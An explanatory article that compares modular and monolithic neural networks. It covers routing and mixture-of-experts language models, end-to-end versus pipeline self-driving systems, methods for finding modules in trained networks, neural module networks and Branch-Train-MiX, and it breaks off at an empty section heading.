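# Modular and monolithic neural networks: how a task is divided among modules and who assigns their roles

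## What a module is, and who gives it its role

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They are arranged in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. Training starts from parameters that are close to random and improves them by gradient descent. This algorithm compares the network's final output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for a very large number of examples. Training is end-to-end when this final error is the only signal and it adjusts all the parts together. Language models learn in the same way from text, which they take in as tokens (words or pieces of words).

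A monolithic network learns as a single whole. Its designers don't build in a division of labour, though one may form. A modular network consists of parts that its designers intend for different kinds of work. Researchers have been building both since the 1980s, and they still disagree about which learns better and whether the parts of a modular network actually become separate and intelligible.

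### Two numbers and a flag

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) give a simple example in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*. The input is a pair of numbers, x, and a flag, c, that means either "add" or "multiply". For x = (1, 2), the correct output is 3 if the flag means "add" and 2 if it means "multiply".

A monolithic network for this task has the form

y = f(x, c)

where f is a single network with a single set of parameters. After training it may well add and multiply correctly. The formula leaves open how it does so. Separate groups of parameters might handle the two operations, or the same parameters might serve both.

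A modular network with two modules has the form

y = Σₘ pₘ fₘ(x, c) = p₁ f₁(x, c) + p₂ f₂(x, c)

Here f₁ and f₂ are small networks, each with its own parameters. The weights p₁ and p₂, which are never negative and sum to one, determine how much each module contributes to the output. The router, called a gating network in older papers, produces these weights.

Suppose first that the flag sets the weights directly, so that p = (1, 0) for "add" and p = (0, 1) for "multiply". The output on an addition example is then f₁(x, c). Module 2 doesn't affect this output, so the gradient for its parameters is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. Module 1 therefore learns only from additions and module 2 only from multiplications. If the trained system adds correctly, module 1 must be the part that adds, because no other part contributes to the answer.

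Training constrains the modules' roles less when the router has its own parameters and learns the weights along with everything else. The error depends only on y, and different divisions of the work can produce the same y. Module 1 may add while module 2 multiplies, or the other way round. Module 1 may do both jobs while the weight of module 2 stays at zero. The two may also share every case. For 1 + 2, module 1 may output 5 and module 2 may output 1, and with weights of one half each the total is 3, which is correct although neither module computed it. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, similarly calls learned routing under-constrained because a task usually has several reasonable decompositions. A module's role, meaning the work it actually does, therefore needs to be distinguished from the work someone intended it to do.

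The router's input also matters. A router that receives the numbers as well as the flag might send large numbers to one module and small numbers to the other, which is not how the task is divided. Mittal and colleagues compare four systems that separate these possibilities.

| System | Output | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | f(x, c) | There are none |
| Modular, router sees everything | Σₘ pₘ fₘ(x, c) | Training, from x and c |
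| Modular, router sees only the flag | Σₘ pₘ fₘ(x, c) | Training, from c alone |
| Modular, weights fixed | Σₘ cₘ fₘ(x, c) | The flag itself |

Given enough capacity, each system in the table can express every function that the one below it can. So a large enough single network can compute anything that a network divided into modules can. Any benefit of modules must therefore come from something else, such as how training goes or what people can do with the parts afterwards.

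The third row of the table has a close historical match. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, placed one of nine objects at one of nine locations on a simulated retina, and used a flag to ask either what the object was or where it was. They supplied three modules: one with 36 hidden units (the units between input and output), one with 18, and one with none. They did not assign tasks to the modules, yet in their simulations the module without hidden units always took the "where" task, which is easy enough for a single layer, and one of the larger modules took the "what" task. The result is encouraging, but the set-up helped a lot, because the router received only the flag and one of the modules was the right size for the easier task. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on a vowel-recognition task that the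 kind of division depended strongly on the router's input.

### Where the boundaries lie, and who decides the roles

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, report that the field has no agreed definition of "module". Their own covers nearly every neural network, since a single layer can count as a module. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, trace some of the confusion to cognitive science. In the 1980s the philosopher Jerry Fodor described the mind as a set of specialised modules with restricted access to one another, while the parallel distributed processing movement saw the brain as a self-organising network of neurons. Many AI researchers kept Fodor's idea of a specialist when they borrowed the word. Others use it for a generalist, a small network copied into many positions, where each copy's role depends on its inputs.

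A narrower definition is more useful for comparing modular networks with monolithic ones. A module is a part of a network that has its own parameters and a boundary, and that someone intends for one part of the work. A layer in a stack is not a module just because it is a layer, and copies that share one set of parameters do not qualify either.

The definition leaves open where the boundaries between modules lie and who decides what each module does, and people often confuse these two questions. In the toy task, the boundaries between f₁ and f₂ were the same whether the flag or training set the weights. Only the way each module got its role changed. An engineer can draw every boundary in a network without knowing what any of the modules does. There have been at least four answers to the question of who decides what each module does.

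In one approach, a designer chooses each module's function. The designer decides, for example, that one module adds and another multiplies, and has the system call each by name. The best-known example is neural module networks, which answer questions about pictures by assembling modules with names like "cat" and "above" in an order taken from the question.

A designer may instead label the data, deciding which examples each module learns from but not what it will compute. Pfeiffer and colleagues write such a scheme as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each task and a column for each module. A system that has to hold a conversation in Swahili might switch on one module for Swahili and one for dialogue. In the toy task, labelling the data is hard to distinguish from naming the function, because the label "add" also names what the module should do. The difference is clearer with a label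 such as "biology", because a designer can train a module on biology texts without knowing what computation those texts require. Naming the function and labelling the data are both forms of fixed assignment, in which a person makes the assignment before training begins.

In learned assignment, the designer chooses the number, size and position of the modules, and training determines what each one does. The modules are identified only by number, so anyone who wants to know what module 17 does has to examine it after training.

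In the remaining approach, an analyst searches for modules in a network that was trained as a whole. Sun and Guyon describe two ways to do this. Filan and colleagues treated a trained network as a graph, used the size of each parameter as the strength of a link, and looked for clusters of neurons linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. Csordás and colleagues looked for masks, which are subsets of the parameters that are responsible on their own for a given class of inputs. The analyst both draws the boundaries and names the parts, and the choice of method can determine where the boundaries fall. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite work by Lange and colleagues in which clusters based on how neurons respond to the input did not match clusters based on how they affect the output. Parts that change with the search method may not have been parts of the network to begin with.

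### Steps, subjects and wiring

Designers also differ over whether to divide work by sub-function or by subject. Modules divided by sub-function work on the same question in turn, each using the previous one's output. To count the red cups in a picture, one module could find the cups, the next could filter out those that are not red, and a third could count what is left. Modules divided by subject are alternatives, such as one for biology and another for computer code, and the router picks between them. Sun and Guyon call the two patterns sequential and parallel, and note that real systems can mix them. The toy task is parallel because each example needs only one operation. A task like (1 + 2) × 4 would be sequential, because the adder's output would go into the multiplier.

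When modules work in sequence, a person can inspect each step's output and may be able to trace an error at the end to one step. Sun and Guyon give the example of a factory that buys material, forges parts and assembles them. If the material was bad, only the buying needs to change. Subject modules don't provide these intermediate outputs, because each does its whole job internally. They also overlap. A module for biology and a module for code both need to handle ordinary English, so either each learns it separately or some shared part of the network has to handle it. However, it is usually far easier to get a label for a text's subject than a correct breakdown of the steps needed to understand it.

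Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish two further properties that people tend to conflate when they call a network "modular". Structural modularity means that connections are dense within the parts of a network and sparse between them. Researchers usually measure it with a score that compares how clustered the connections are with what would be expected in a random graph. For two equal, densely wired modules, the score is 0 when every possible link between them exists and 0.5 when there are none. Functional specialisation is the degree to which different parts do different sub-tasks. A wiring diagram can't establish this, so researchers have to test the network's behaviour, for example by ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing what the network can no longer do.

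A network could have structural modularity without functional specialisation. For example, two modules with no links between them could each handle half of the additions and half of the multiplications. Béna and Goodman found that, in small artificial networks, structural modularity did not in general guarantee functional specialisation.

### A scheme for comparing designs

Pfeiffer and colleagues classify modular designs along four dimensions, the first three of which correspond closely to parts of the toy formula. Computation is what a module is made of, the fₘ in the formula. A module can be an entire network, a single layer, or an adapter, which is a small set of new parameters inserted into an existing network. Routing is how the weights pₘ are set, either by a fixed rule or by learning. Aggregation is how the modules' outputs combine. The toy task uses a weighted sum, while in the find,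 filter and count example one module's output becomes the next one's input. The fourth dimension is the training setting. Modules may be trained with the rest of the network from the beginning, added one at a time as new tasks come up, or inserted into a finished network whose own parameters stay frozen.

In theory, a designer can choose along each dimension independently. But according to the survey, most methods route and aggregate in a single step, because the same scores that select the modules also weight their outputs.

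Routing can also be soft or hard. Soft routing runs every module on every input and uses the weights to blend their outputs. This works well with gradient descent, but the computation grows with the number of modules. Hard routing needs less computation because it runs only the chosen modules. However, a small change in the router's parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Large language models mostly use a compromise, the mixture of experts, which is a layer of many parallel modules called experts. For each token, the router scores all the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and blends their outputs.

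### From expert networks to language models

Fixed and learned assignment are about equally old. Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton presented the idea of expert networks under a gating network at a summer school in 1988, and a year later Hampshire and Waibel described a version for tasks whose division the designer knows in advance. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, then published a procedure in which the experts compete for training cases. On a task of telling four vowels apart, they found that mixtures of very simple experts matched ordinary networks in accuracy after about half as many passes through the data. Every expert ran on every input, so adding experts meant adding computation. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues avoided this with a router that runs only a few experts at a time. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language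 Models* (Li, 2026) traces the designs that followed. GShard put expert layers into the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and reached more than 600 billion parameters. Switch Transformer cut the number of active experts to one per token. Mixtral, with eight large experts in a layer and two active, brought the design to general-purpose models with downloadable weights. DeepSeekMoE split the experts into smaller ones and kept some of them permanently on for knowledge that every token needs. According to Li, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts and runs eight of them per token, so that 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at once. A later Moonshot AI model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena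 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. The experts of 1991 were meant to divide up the task, whereas large language models use experts mainly to hold more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token, and the experts' roles are a by-product of training.

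## The case for one network trained as a whole

People who favour monolithic networks see a designed division of labour mainly as a restriction, since a large enough single network can compute anything that a divided one can. If the designer divided the task badly, training has to work around the mistake. Each module passes only a summary to the next, so information is lost, and any mistake in that summary becomes part of the next module's input. They also point to the history of AI, in which methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods with more human knowledge built in.

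### What gets lost between modules

Suppose a car has one module, g, that turns sensor readings s into a description of the scene, and another, h, that turns the description into a plan:

plan = h(g(s))

If two scenes produce the same description, the car will do the same thing in both, however good h is. For example, if the description gives only a position and a speed for each pedestrian, h can't distinguish someone who has stopped to let the car pass from someone who has stopped to read a phone and may step out at any moment. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, says more generally that no list of variables is sufficient for being a good driver.

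A richer description would lose less, but someone has to decide what goes into it. In a traditional pipeline, engineers train g to match human labels and train h separately. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the measures used to train perception may have little to do with good planning. For example, a detector can lose as many points for missing a parked car down a side street as for missing a cyclist just ahead. Under joint training, the error in the plan passes back through h to the description and then to the parameters of g, so g learns to keep whatever affects the plan. This works only if the description consists of continuous numbers. If g outputs only a list of the objects above some confidence threshold, there is usually no gradient for training g, as with hard routing.

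Errors can compound across stages. If three stages are each right 95% of the time, independently, and none can correct another, all three are right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). Real systems can do better or worse than this, because many perception errors make no difference to the plan, but a planner trained only on perfect descriptions may react badly to a slightly wrong one. Joint training at least exposes the later parts to the mistakes the earlier parts actually make.

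### The argument from scale

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) describes four fields where search or learning beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess programmers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges and cylinders.

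Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, the available computation is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system, and it does help. Over a longer period, a general method benefits from the extra computation, while built-in knowledge complicates the system and eventually holds it back. Sutton concedes that using human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but says they usually do in practice.

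The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human contribution had moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, the main success in computer vision, have a front end that people designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Learning this from scratch would make training take many times more computation. People also choose the architecture and label the data, and Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand". He also expected slowing progress in chips to make the reliance on computation impractical.

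The growth of language models since then has favoured Sutton on that last point. Brooks's point about convolution is harder to dismiss, and Sutton's own essay lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems still build in. The disagreement is partly about which kinds of structure count as human knowledge. A designer who specifies a pedestrian detector builds in a theory of how to drive, but the 384 numbered experts and router in Kimi K2 build in almost no theory of language. Sutton's argument is therefore much stronger against modules with fixed functions than against modules that learn their roles in training.

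### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have argued for years about whether to use one network trained as a whole. The traditional design is a pipeline in which perception finds the vehicles, people and lanes, prediction forecasts where everything will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The stages exchange data that engineers can read, such as boxes with speeds attached. If the car hits a traffic cone, engineers can check whether perception failed to detect the cone or planning failed to avoid it.

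A driving system can also be a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. ALVINN, an experimental system, did this before modern deep learning, and PilotNet did it on real roads in 2016 after learning from human drivers. Guan and colleagues describe two weaknesses of such systems. First, the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on the destination, so later designs also gave the network a command such as "turn left". Second, when a network learns by imitating good drivers, its training data rarely includes the situations that its own small errors lead to. A single network doesn't pass errors between stages, but its errors can still build up over time, because a slight drift puts the car in an unfamiliar position, where it drifts further.

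Two companies now sell versions of the single-network idea. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, says its approach replaces the modular stack with "one end-to-end neural network". Tesla also moved away from a modular system, though its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that system was much easier to debug. Elluswamy explained the change in a post on X, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* and reproduced in the blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. Elluswamy writes that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined", and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down. One example is a large puddle in the car's lane. Driving into the oncoming lane is normally dangerous,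 but here the road ahead is visibly clear, and a person sees at once that it is better to go around the puddle. Few programmers would have written a rule for this case. Elluswamy also cites the bitter lesson.

A third design, between the pipeline and the single network, keeps the named stages but trains them together. The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It has stages for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, forecasting which areas will be occupied, and planning. The stages pass each other learned vectors, called queries, which can carry more information than a bounding box and let gradients flow between stages. Each stage is also trained to match labels for its own task, so people can still read its output. Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping stages for 6 passes through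 the data, then the whole system for 20. They found this more stable than training the whole system from the start.

They then removed stages to see what each contributed. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and how often the planned path would have led to a collision.

| Design | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no intermediate stages | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
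| All tasks as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasts feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Occupancy forecasts added | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The planner did better with named stages than without them, which is evidence against removing all structure. Part of the advantage probably comes from the labels. The full system learned from human annotations of objects, lanes and movements, while the planner on its own learned only from the human driver's path. Some of it also comes from a last step that moves the planned path away from areas that the occupancy stage marks as occupied. In a separate test, this step cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%. The readable intermediate output was therefore useful while the system was running, as well as in training.

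The table isn't conclusive, for two reasons. It has no row for the same stages trained separately, so it doesn't measure what joint training adds. Hu and colleagues also tested on recorded drives, where the path the system proposes doesn't affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues warn that such tests can't measure recovery from the system's own mistakes and can reward shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the car's current speed. *UniTeD* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. With the same type of planner, learning perception and planning jointly scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a composite driving score, than keeping them separate. This supports the argument about interface loss, though the result comes from one system on one benchmark.

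Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, has moved a long way towards joint training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the industry's early designs, with one module for pedestrians, another for cars and another for traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. It recommends fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. But it also rejects a single network that maps pixels directly to steering, calling it a black box. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast module combines the sensor data, a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path. Learned vectors connect the components, and gradients flow through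 all of them. The system also outputs readable objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks every planned path before the car follows it.

The reason for keeping these readable parts is safety. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, points out that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't be refreshed like a web page. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, as Tesla and Wayve do in presenting their systems as simpler than Waymo's. According to Understanding AI, Wayve's own diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system".

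Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov observes that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train a system with modules this way too. The three companies now largely agree on joint training, but they still dispute how many components a system should have and which outputs people should be able to read. Guan and colleagues see the same shift among researchers, who now ask where to put the interfaces that safety checks and debugging need. They also acknowledge that when a jointly trained system fails, it can be harder to find the part responsible.

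### The same network, trained in parts and as a whole

Driving systems differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of joint training. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019) came closer to isolating it in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, using the much simpler problem of sorting a list of digits. Their network imitates selection sort, a standard algorithm that uses two pointers, A and B, to mark positions in the list. One module moves A a step to the right, another moves B, a third returns B to the position just after A, and a fourth swaps the two marked digits. A control module takes the list and the pointers as input and selects the next operation or stops the process.

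The researchers trained this network in two ways. In one, each module learned its own job from examples before the modules were assembled. In the other, they assembled the network first and trained it on complete sorts. Training in parts was faster by orders of magnitude, even counting the total time for all the modules. Training as a whole was also unstable, and results varied a lot from run to run. However, as lists grew longer than any in the training data, the accuracy of the network trained as a whole fell slowly, while that of the network trained in parts fell sharply.

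Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspect that the separately trained modules generalised worse partly because of the conditions imposed on their training. Each module had to produce nearly exact outputs from noisy inputs so that the modules would fit together later. The network trained as a whole had no such requirements, and it received larger and more varied gradients because errors accumulated over every step of the sort. When the researchers raised the learning rate for separate training fivefold, training time fell by more than half and generalisation improved slightly. The poorer generalisation may therefore not be inherent in separate training.

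This result also does not show that monolithic networks work better. Both versions had the same designed modules, and the whole network learned which operation to use at each step from recorded runs of the algorithm. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also tried an ordinary recurrent network without these modules, and it never found a valid solution.

### Looking for the structure afterwards

Defenders of monolithic networks argue that training may produce structure that nobody designed, which researchers can look for afterwards. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can tell what the parts of such a network do. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) presents a way to look for this structure at the level of individual weights, the parameters on the connections between units.

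They first train a network on the full task and freeze its weights. They then choose a sub-task, such as addition, and learn a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight wᵢ gets a score lᵢ, which determines the probability of keeping it:

wᵢ′ = bᵢwᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 with probability σ(lᵢ) and 0 otherwise

Here σ is a function that turns any score into a probability. At first, every weight has a 90% chance of staying. Training then changes only the scores, to minimise

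error on the sub-task + α Σ lᵢ

The second term lowers the score of every weight that the sub-task doesn't need, and α sets how strongly. The remaining weights form the network's module for addition. Repeating the procedure for multiplication gives another mask, and the overlap between the two shows how many weights the operations share. Researchers can also invert a mask, removing exactly the weights it kept. If addition then fails while multiplication still works, the removed weights were needed only for addition. This check is important because learning a mask is a kind of training, and could in principle create a working adder that the full network never used.

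Csordás and colleagues looked for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever the network performs it. On a task of adding or multiplying two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, they found some specialisation. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. In a simple feedforward network, the weights for one operation tended to carry out that operation even when the input specified the other.

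Networks trained to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums, learned to add twice, although a single adder would have been enough. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut that sum's accuracy from 100% to 2%, while the second sum stayed at 100%. In a feedforward network, the first sum's accuracy fell to 20% and the second's was 94%. Whether two computations shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same computation.

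Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network has to get data to the right place. To add two pairs of numbers with the same adder, it has to bring both pairs there in the same format and send each result to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move data also transform it, so learning a second adder is easier. The researchers found similar duplication in a series of image tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network reused later layers only when it ran out of free weights.

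They also tested whether networks learn general rules for combining words, using a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice". They trained a network on all kinds of command, then learned a mask on a subset that contained all the words and rules but not every combination. The masked network did badly on the missing combinations, so the original network had evidently relied on separate weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules covered them all.

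These were small networks from 2020, and the results don't show that today's language models duplicate work in the same way. But the results do weaken the case for leaving everything to training. The networks solved their tasks and contained identifiable parts, but they learned the same sub-task more than once. A designer who knows that two sub-tasks are the same can build one module and call it twice.

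The method also requires an analyst to name the sub-task first, which the graph clustering of Filan and colleagues does not. In their 2020 experiments, small image classifiers that had been trained and then pruned of their weakest connections were more clustered than untrained networks, and often more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Their 2021 follow-up also found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones. Csordás and colleagues object that such clusters may not correspond to functions, because two computations can pass through the same neurons while using different weights.

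In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a small number of active "features", many of which match a recognisable topic. For each prompt, they took the most active features in every layer and linked those in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together (a correlation above 0.9). They discarded features active in more than 1% of ordinary text, which left small connected groups. A prompt about the capital of China produced one group for China and another for capital cities.

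They then tested the groups by switching them off or amplifying them. Switching off the China group changed the model's top answer from Beijing to Madrid, with Warsaw and Rome next. The model still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. When they also amplified the Nigeria group, it answered Abuja. For questions about countries, swapping one country for another in this way produced the intended wrong answer 96% of the time, and swapping both the country and the type of fact worked 90% of the time.

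The method was much less reliable for verbs. Swapping one verb for another worked 48% of the time, and redirecting the model towards a synonym, an antonym or a past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues also had to use some judgement in choosing the groups. For translations and verbs, no single group was enough, so they merged several that looked relevant. Automatically generated descriptions of the features were a poor guide, and mislabelled some features for human languages as being about programming. The groups are also modules only in a loose sense, because they are patterns of activity and not sets of parameters with a boundary. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained as a whole can contain parts that people can find and manipulate with predictable results, though the verb results suggest that not everything the model does breaks down like this.

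### When modules form without a designer

Brains and other living networks are modular although nobody designed them. Experiments with simulated evolution suggest two conditions that produce modularity. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits while switching repeatedly between goals that combined the same sub-goals in different ways. The circuits became modular, with parts matching the sub-goals, and adapted quickly after each switch. Circuits evolved under a constant goal were generally not modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) showed that modules can evolve without changing goals. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of a simulated retina. Selection for performance alone rarely produced modules, but selection for both performance and fewer connections did.

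Ordinary training of a monolithic network involves neither condition. It usually mixes all the tasks together throughout, so being able to recombine parts quickly gives no advantage. It also adjusts the strengths of a fixed set of connections and, by default, doesn't penalize their use. The lack of modules in such a network is therefore weak evidence that modules are useless for its task.

The simulations used evolution, which keeps the best of many random variants, so they don't show that gradient descent would produce modules under the same pressures. Pruning is roughly comparable to penalizing connections, which may partly explain why Filan and colleagues found clusters in pruned networks. Other researchers have added penalties to training that push weights into separate groups. But pruning and these penalties both act on the wiring, and Béna and Goodman's experiments show that parts of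 a network that are wired separately don't necessarily do different work.

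## The case for fixing each module's role in advance

Since separately wired modules don't necessarily do different work, some designers decide before training starts what each module will do. They want a system whose structure shows how it reaches an answer. If one module is assigned to find dogs and the next to keep only the black ones, an engineer can inspect what passes between them and see where a wrong answer began. The engineer can also test the dog finder alone, on pictures in which someone has marked the dogs. This assumes that the modules do their assigned jobs, which researchers have to test separately.

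### Building a network for each question

Neural module networks take this idea furthest. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) observed that "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". So they kept a stock of small networks and combined them differently for each question.

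The stock contains five types of module. An "attend" module takes the picture and produces a heatmap that should be bright wherever a particular thing, such as a dog, appears. A "re-attend" module changes a heatmap, for example by shifting the bright area upwards for the word "above". A "combine" module merges two heatmaps. For the word "and", it should keep only the areas that are bright in both. The other two types produce answers. A "classify" module names a property of the bright area, such as its colour, and a "measure" module turns a heatmap into a yes, a no or a number.

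Suppose the question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?". An off-the-shelf grammatical parser works out which words depend on which, and fixed rules reduce the result to a skeleton. More rules then turn the skeleton into modules. Each innermost word becomes an attend module. A word that applies to one thing becomes a re-attend module, and a word that joins two things becomes a combine module. The outermost word becomes a measure module for a yes-or-no question and a classify module for any other. The result is a program:

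`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Read from the inside out, the program finds the circles, shifts attention to the area above them, finds the red things, keeps the overlap and checks whether anything is left.

Training uses only pictures, questions and answers. The error in the answer passes back through the modules the program used, so the circle module learns from every question that mentions a circle, without labels for where the circles are. The designer fixes when each module runs and what it connects to, and Andreas and colleagues expected each module to specialise as a result.

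On a large collection of photographs with questions written by people, the system arranged about 2,000 modules into more than 66,000 layouts. Its accuracy of 55.1% was the best at the time, according to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of such systems (Berlot-Attwell, 2021). On a set of artificial pictures with more complicated questions, it beat its competitors by up to 25 percentage points. It could also answer questions that needed one more module than any in its training data. However, Berlot-Attwell points out that these pictures showed equal-sized shapes on a three-by-three grid. This uniformity helped modules like "above", which receive a heatmap but not the picture, and so can't allow for large or partly hidden objects.

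### "All the dogs are black"

Later module networks use more familiar names for the steps. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give this program for the sentence "All the dogs are black":

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers match. In their system, an object detector first draws boxes around the objects in the picture. The find and filter modules then give each box a probability of belonging in their output. For a picture of a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat, the modules should ideally produce the following.

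| Step | Expected output |
|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | Black dog 1, brown dog 1, black cat 0 |
| `count(find[dogs])` | 2 |
| `filter[black](find[dogs])` | Black dog 1, brown dog 0, black cat 0 |
| `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` | 1 |
| `equal(2, 1)` | False |

The cat is black, but the filter module chooses only among the boxes that the find module has passed on, so it should leave the cat out.

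Suppose the system wrongly answers "True". The find module may have missed the brown dog, making both counts 1, or it may have found both dogs and the filter module failed to remove the brown one, making both counts 2. A monolithic network would output only the wrong answer in either case. In the modular system, an engineer can read the modules' outputs in order, see which module failed first and retrain or replace it.

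Designers can also write some of the modules by hand. Berlot-Attwell describes the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, in which most operations are fixed code and the system learns only to recognise properties such as colour and shape. Training can't change what a hand-written counting step does. After 100 example images of a new colour, this system reached 93.9% accuracy, about five to six percentage points higher than either of two module networks with trained operations.

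Fixed roles should also let a network answer new kinds of question by rearranging known modules, but this has worked less reliably. The CLOSURE test takes networks trained on questions about computer-generated objects and gives them new question patterns made from the same operations. Berlot-Attwell reports that one module network failed this test even when researchers supplied the correct programs. A second design, whose modules passed each other short lists of numbers instead of large blocks of image features, did almost perfectly on all but one family of questions. The two designs also differed in other ways, so message size may not explain the difference in results. Still, the first network's failure shows that modules with the right names, connected in the right order, may not work in new combinations.

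### Experts for chosen subjects

Nobody has a comparable list of steps for everything a language model does, so developers of language models have fixed roles by subject instead.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token on its own. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a trained language model from Meta. They trained one copy further on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between the copies. They then combined the three copies and the original into a single model, using their feedforward parts as four experts in every layer and averaging the attention parts and everything else. This averaging relies on the assumption that attention differs less between subjects than the feedforward parts do. Starting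 all the copies from the same parameters also helps.

The new model still needed routers, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues added one to each layer and trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens. Each router learned to pick two experts for each token. The table compares the result with several alternatives.

| Model | Maths | Code | Knowledge | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
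| Llama-2 7B, the starting model | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| One network trained further on all the data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Separate expert models whose predictions are averaged | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 43.4 |
| Four identical experts whose roles are left to training | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

Both mixtures of experts did clearly better than the single network, though they also use more parameters for each token. Choosing the experts' subjects in advance made a much smaller difference, gaining 0.6 points on average over learned roles with about the same amount of computation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute the gain in efficiency to training the experts in parallel. Because the copies didn't have to stay synchronised, the system processed more than twice as much data. The result is a good argument for training experts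 separately, but only weak evidence that mathematics, code and Wikipedia are the right division.

The final stage of training also weakened the link between each expert and the subject the designers first trained it on, because the router determined what the expert was used for. Load balancing is a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. In a shorter version of this stage without this penalty, the router used the mathematics expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. With load balancing, the code expert became the dominant expert for both code and mathematics. The score on one coding test rose from 19.5 to 27.4, while the score on a test of school mathematics fell from 34.6 to 29.8.

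### Experts that an owner can withdraw

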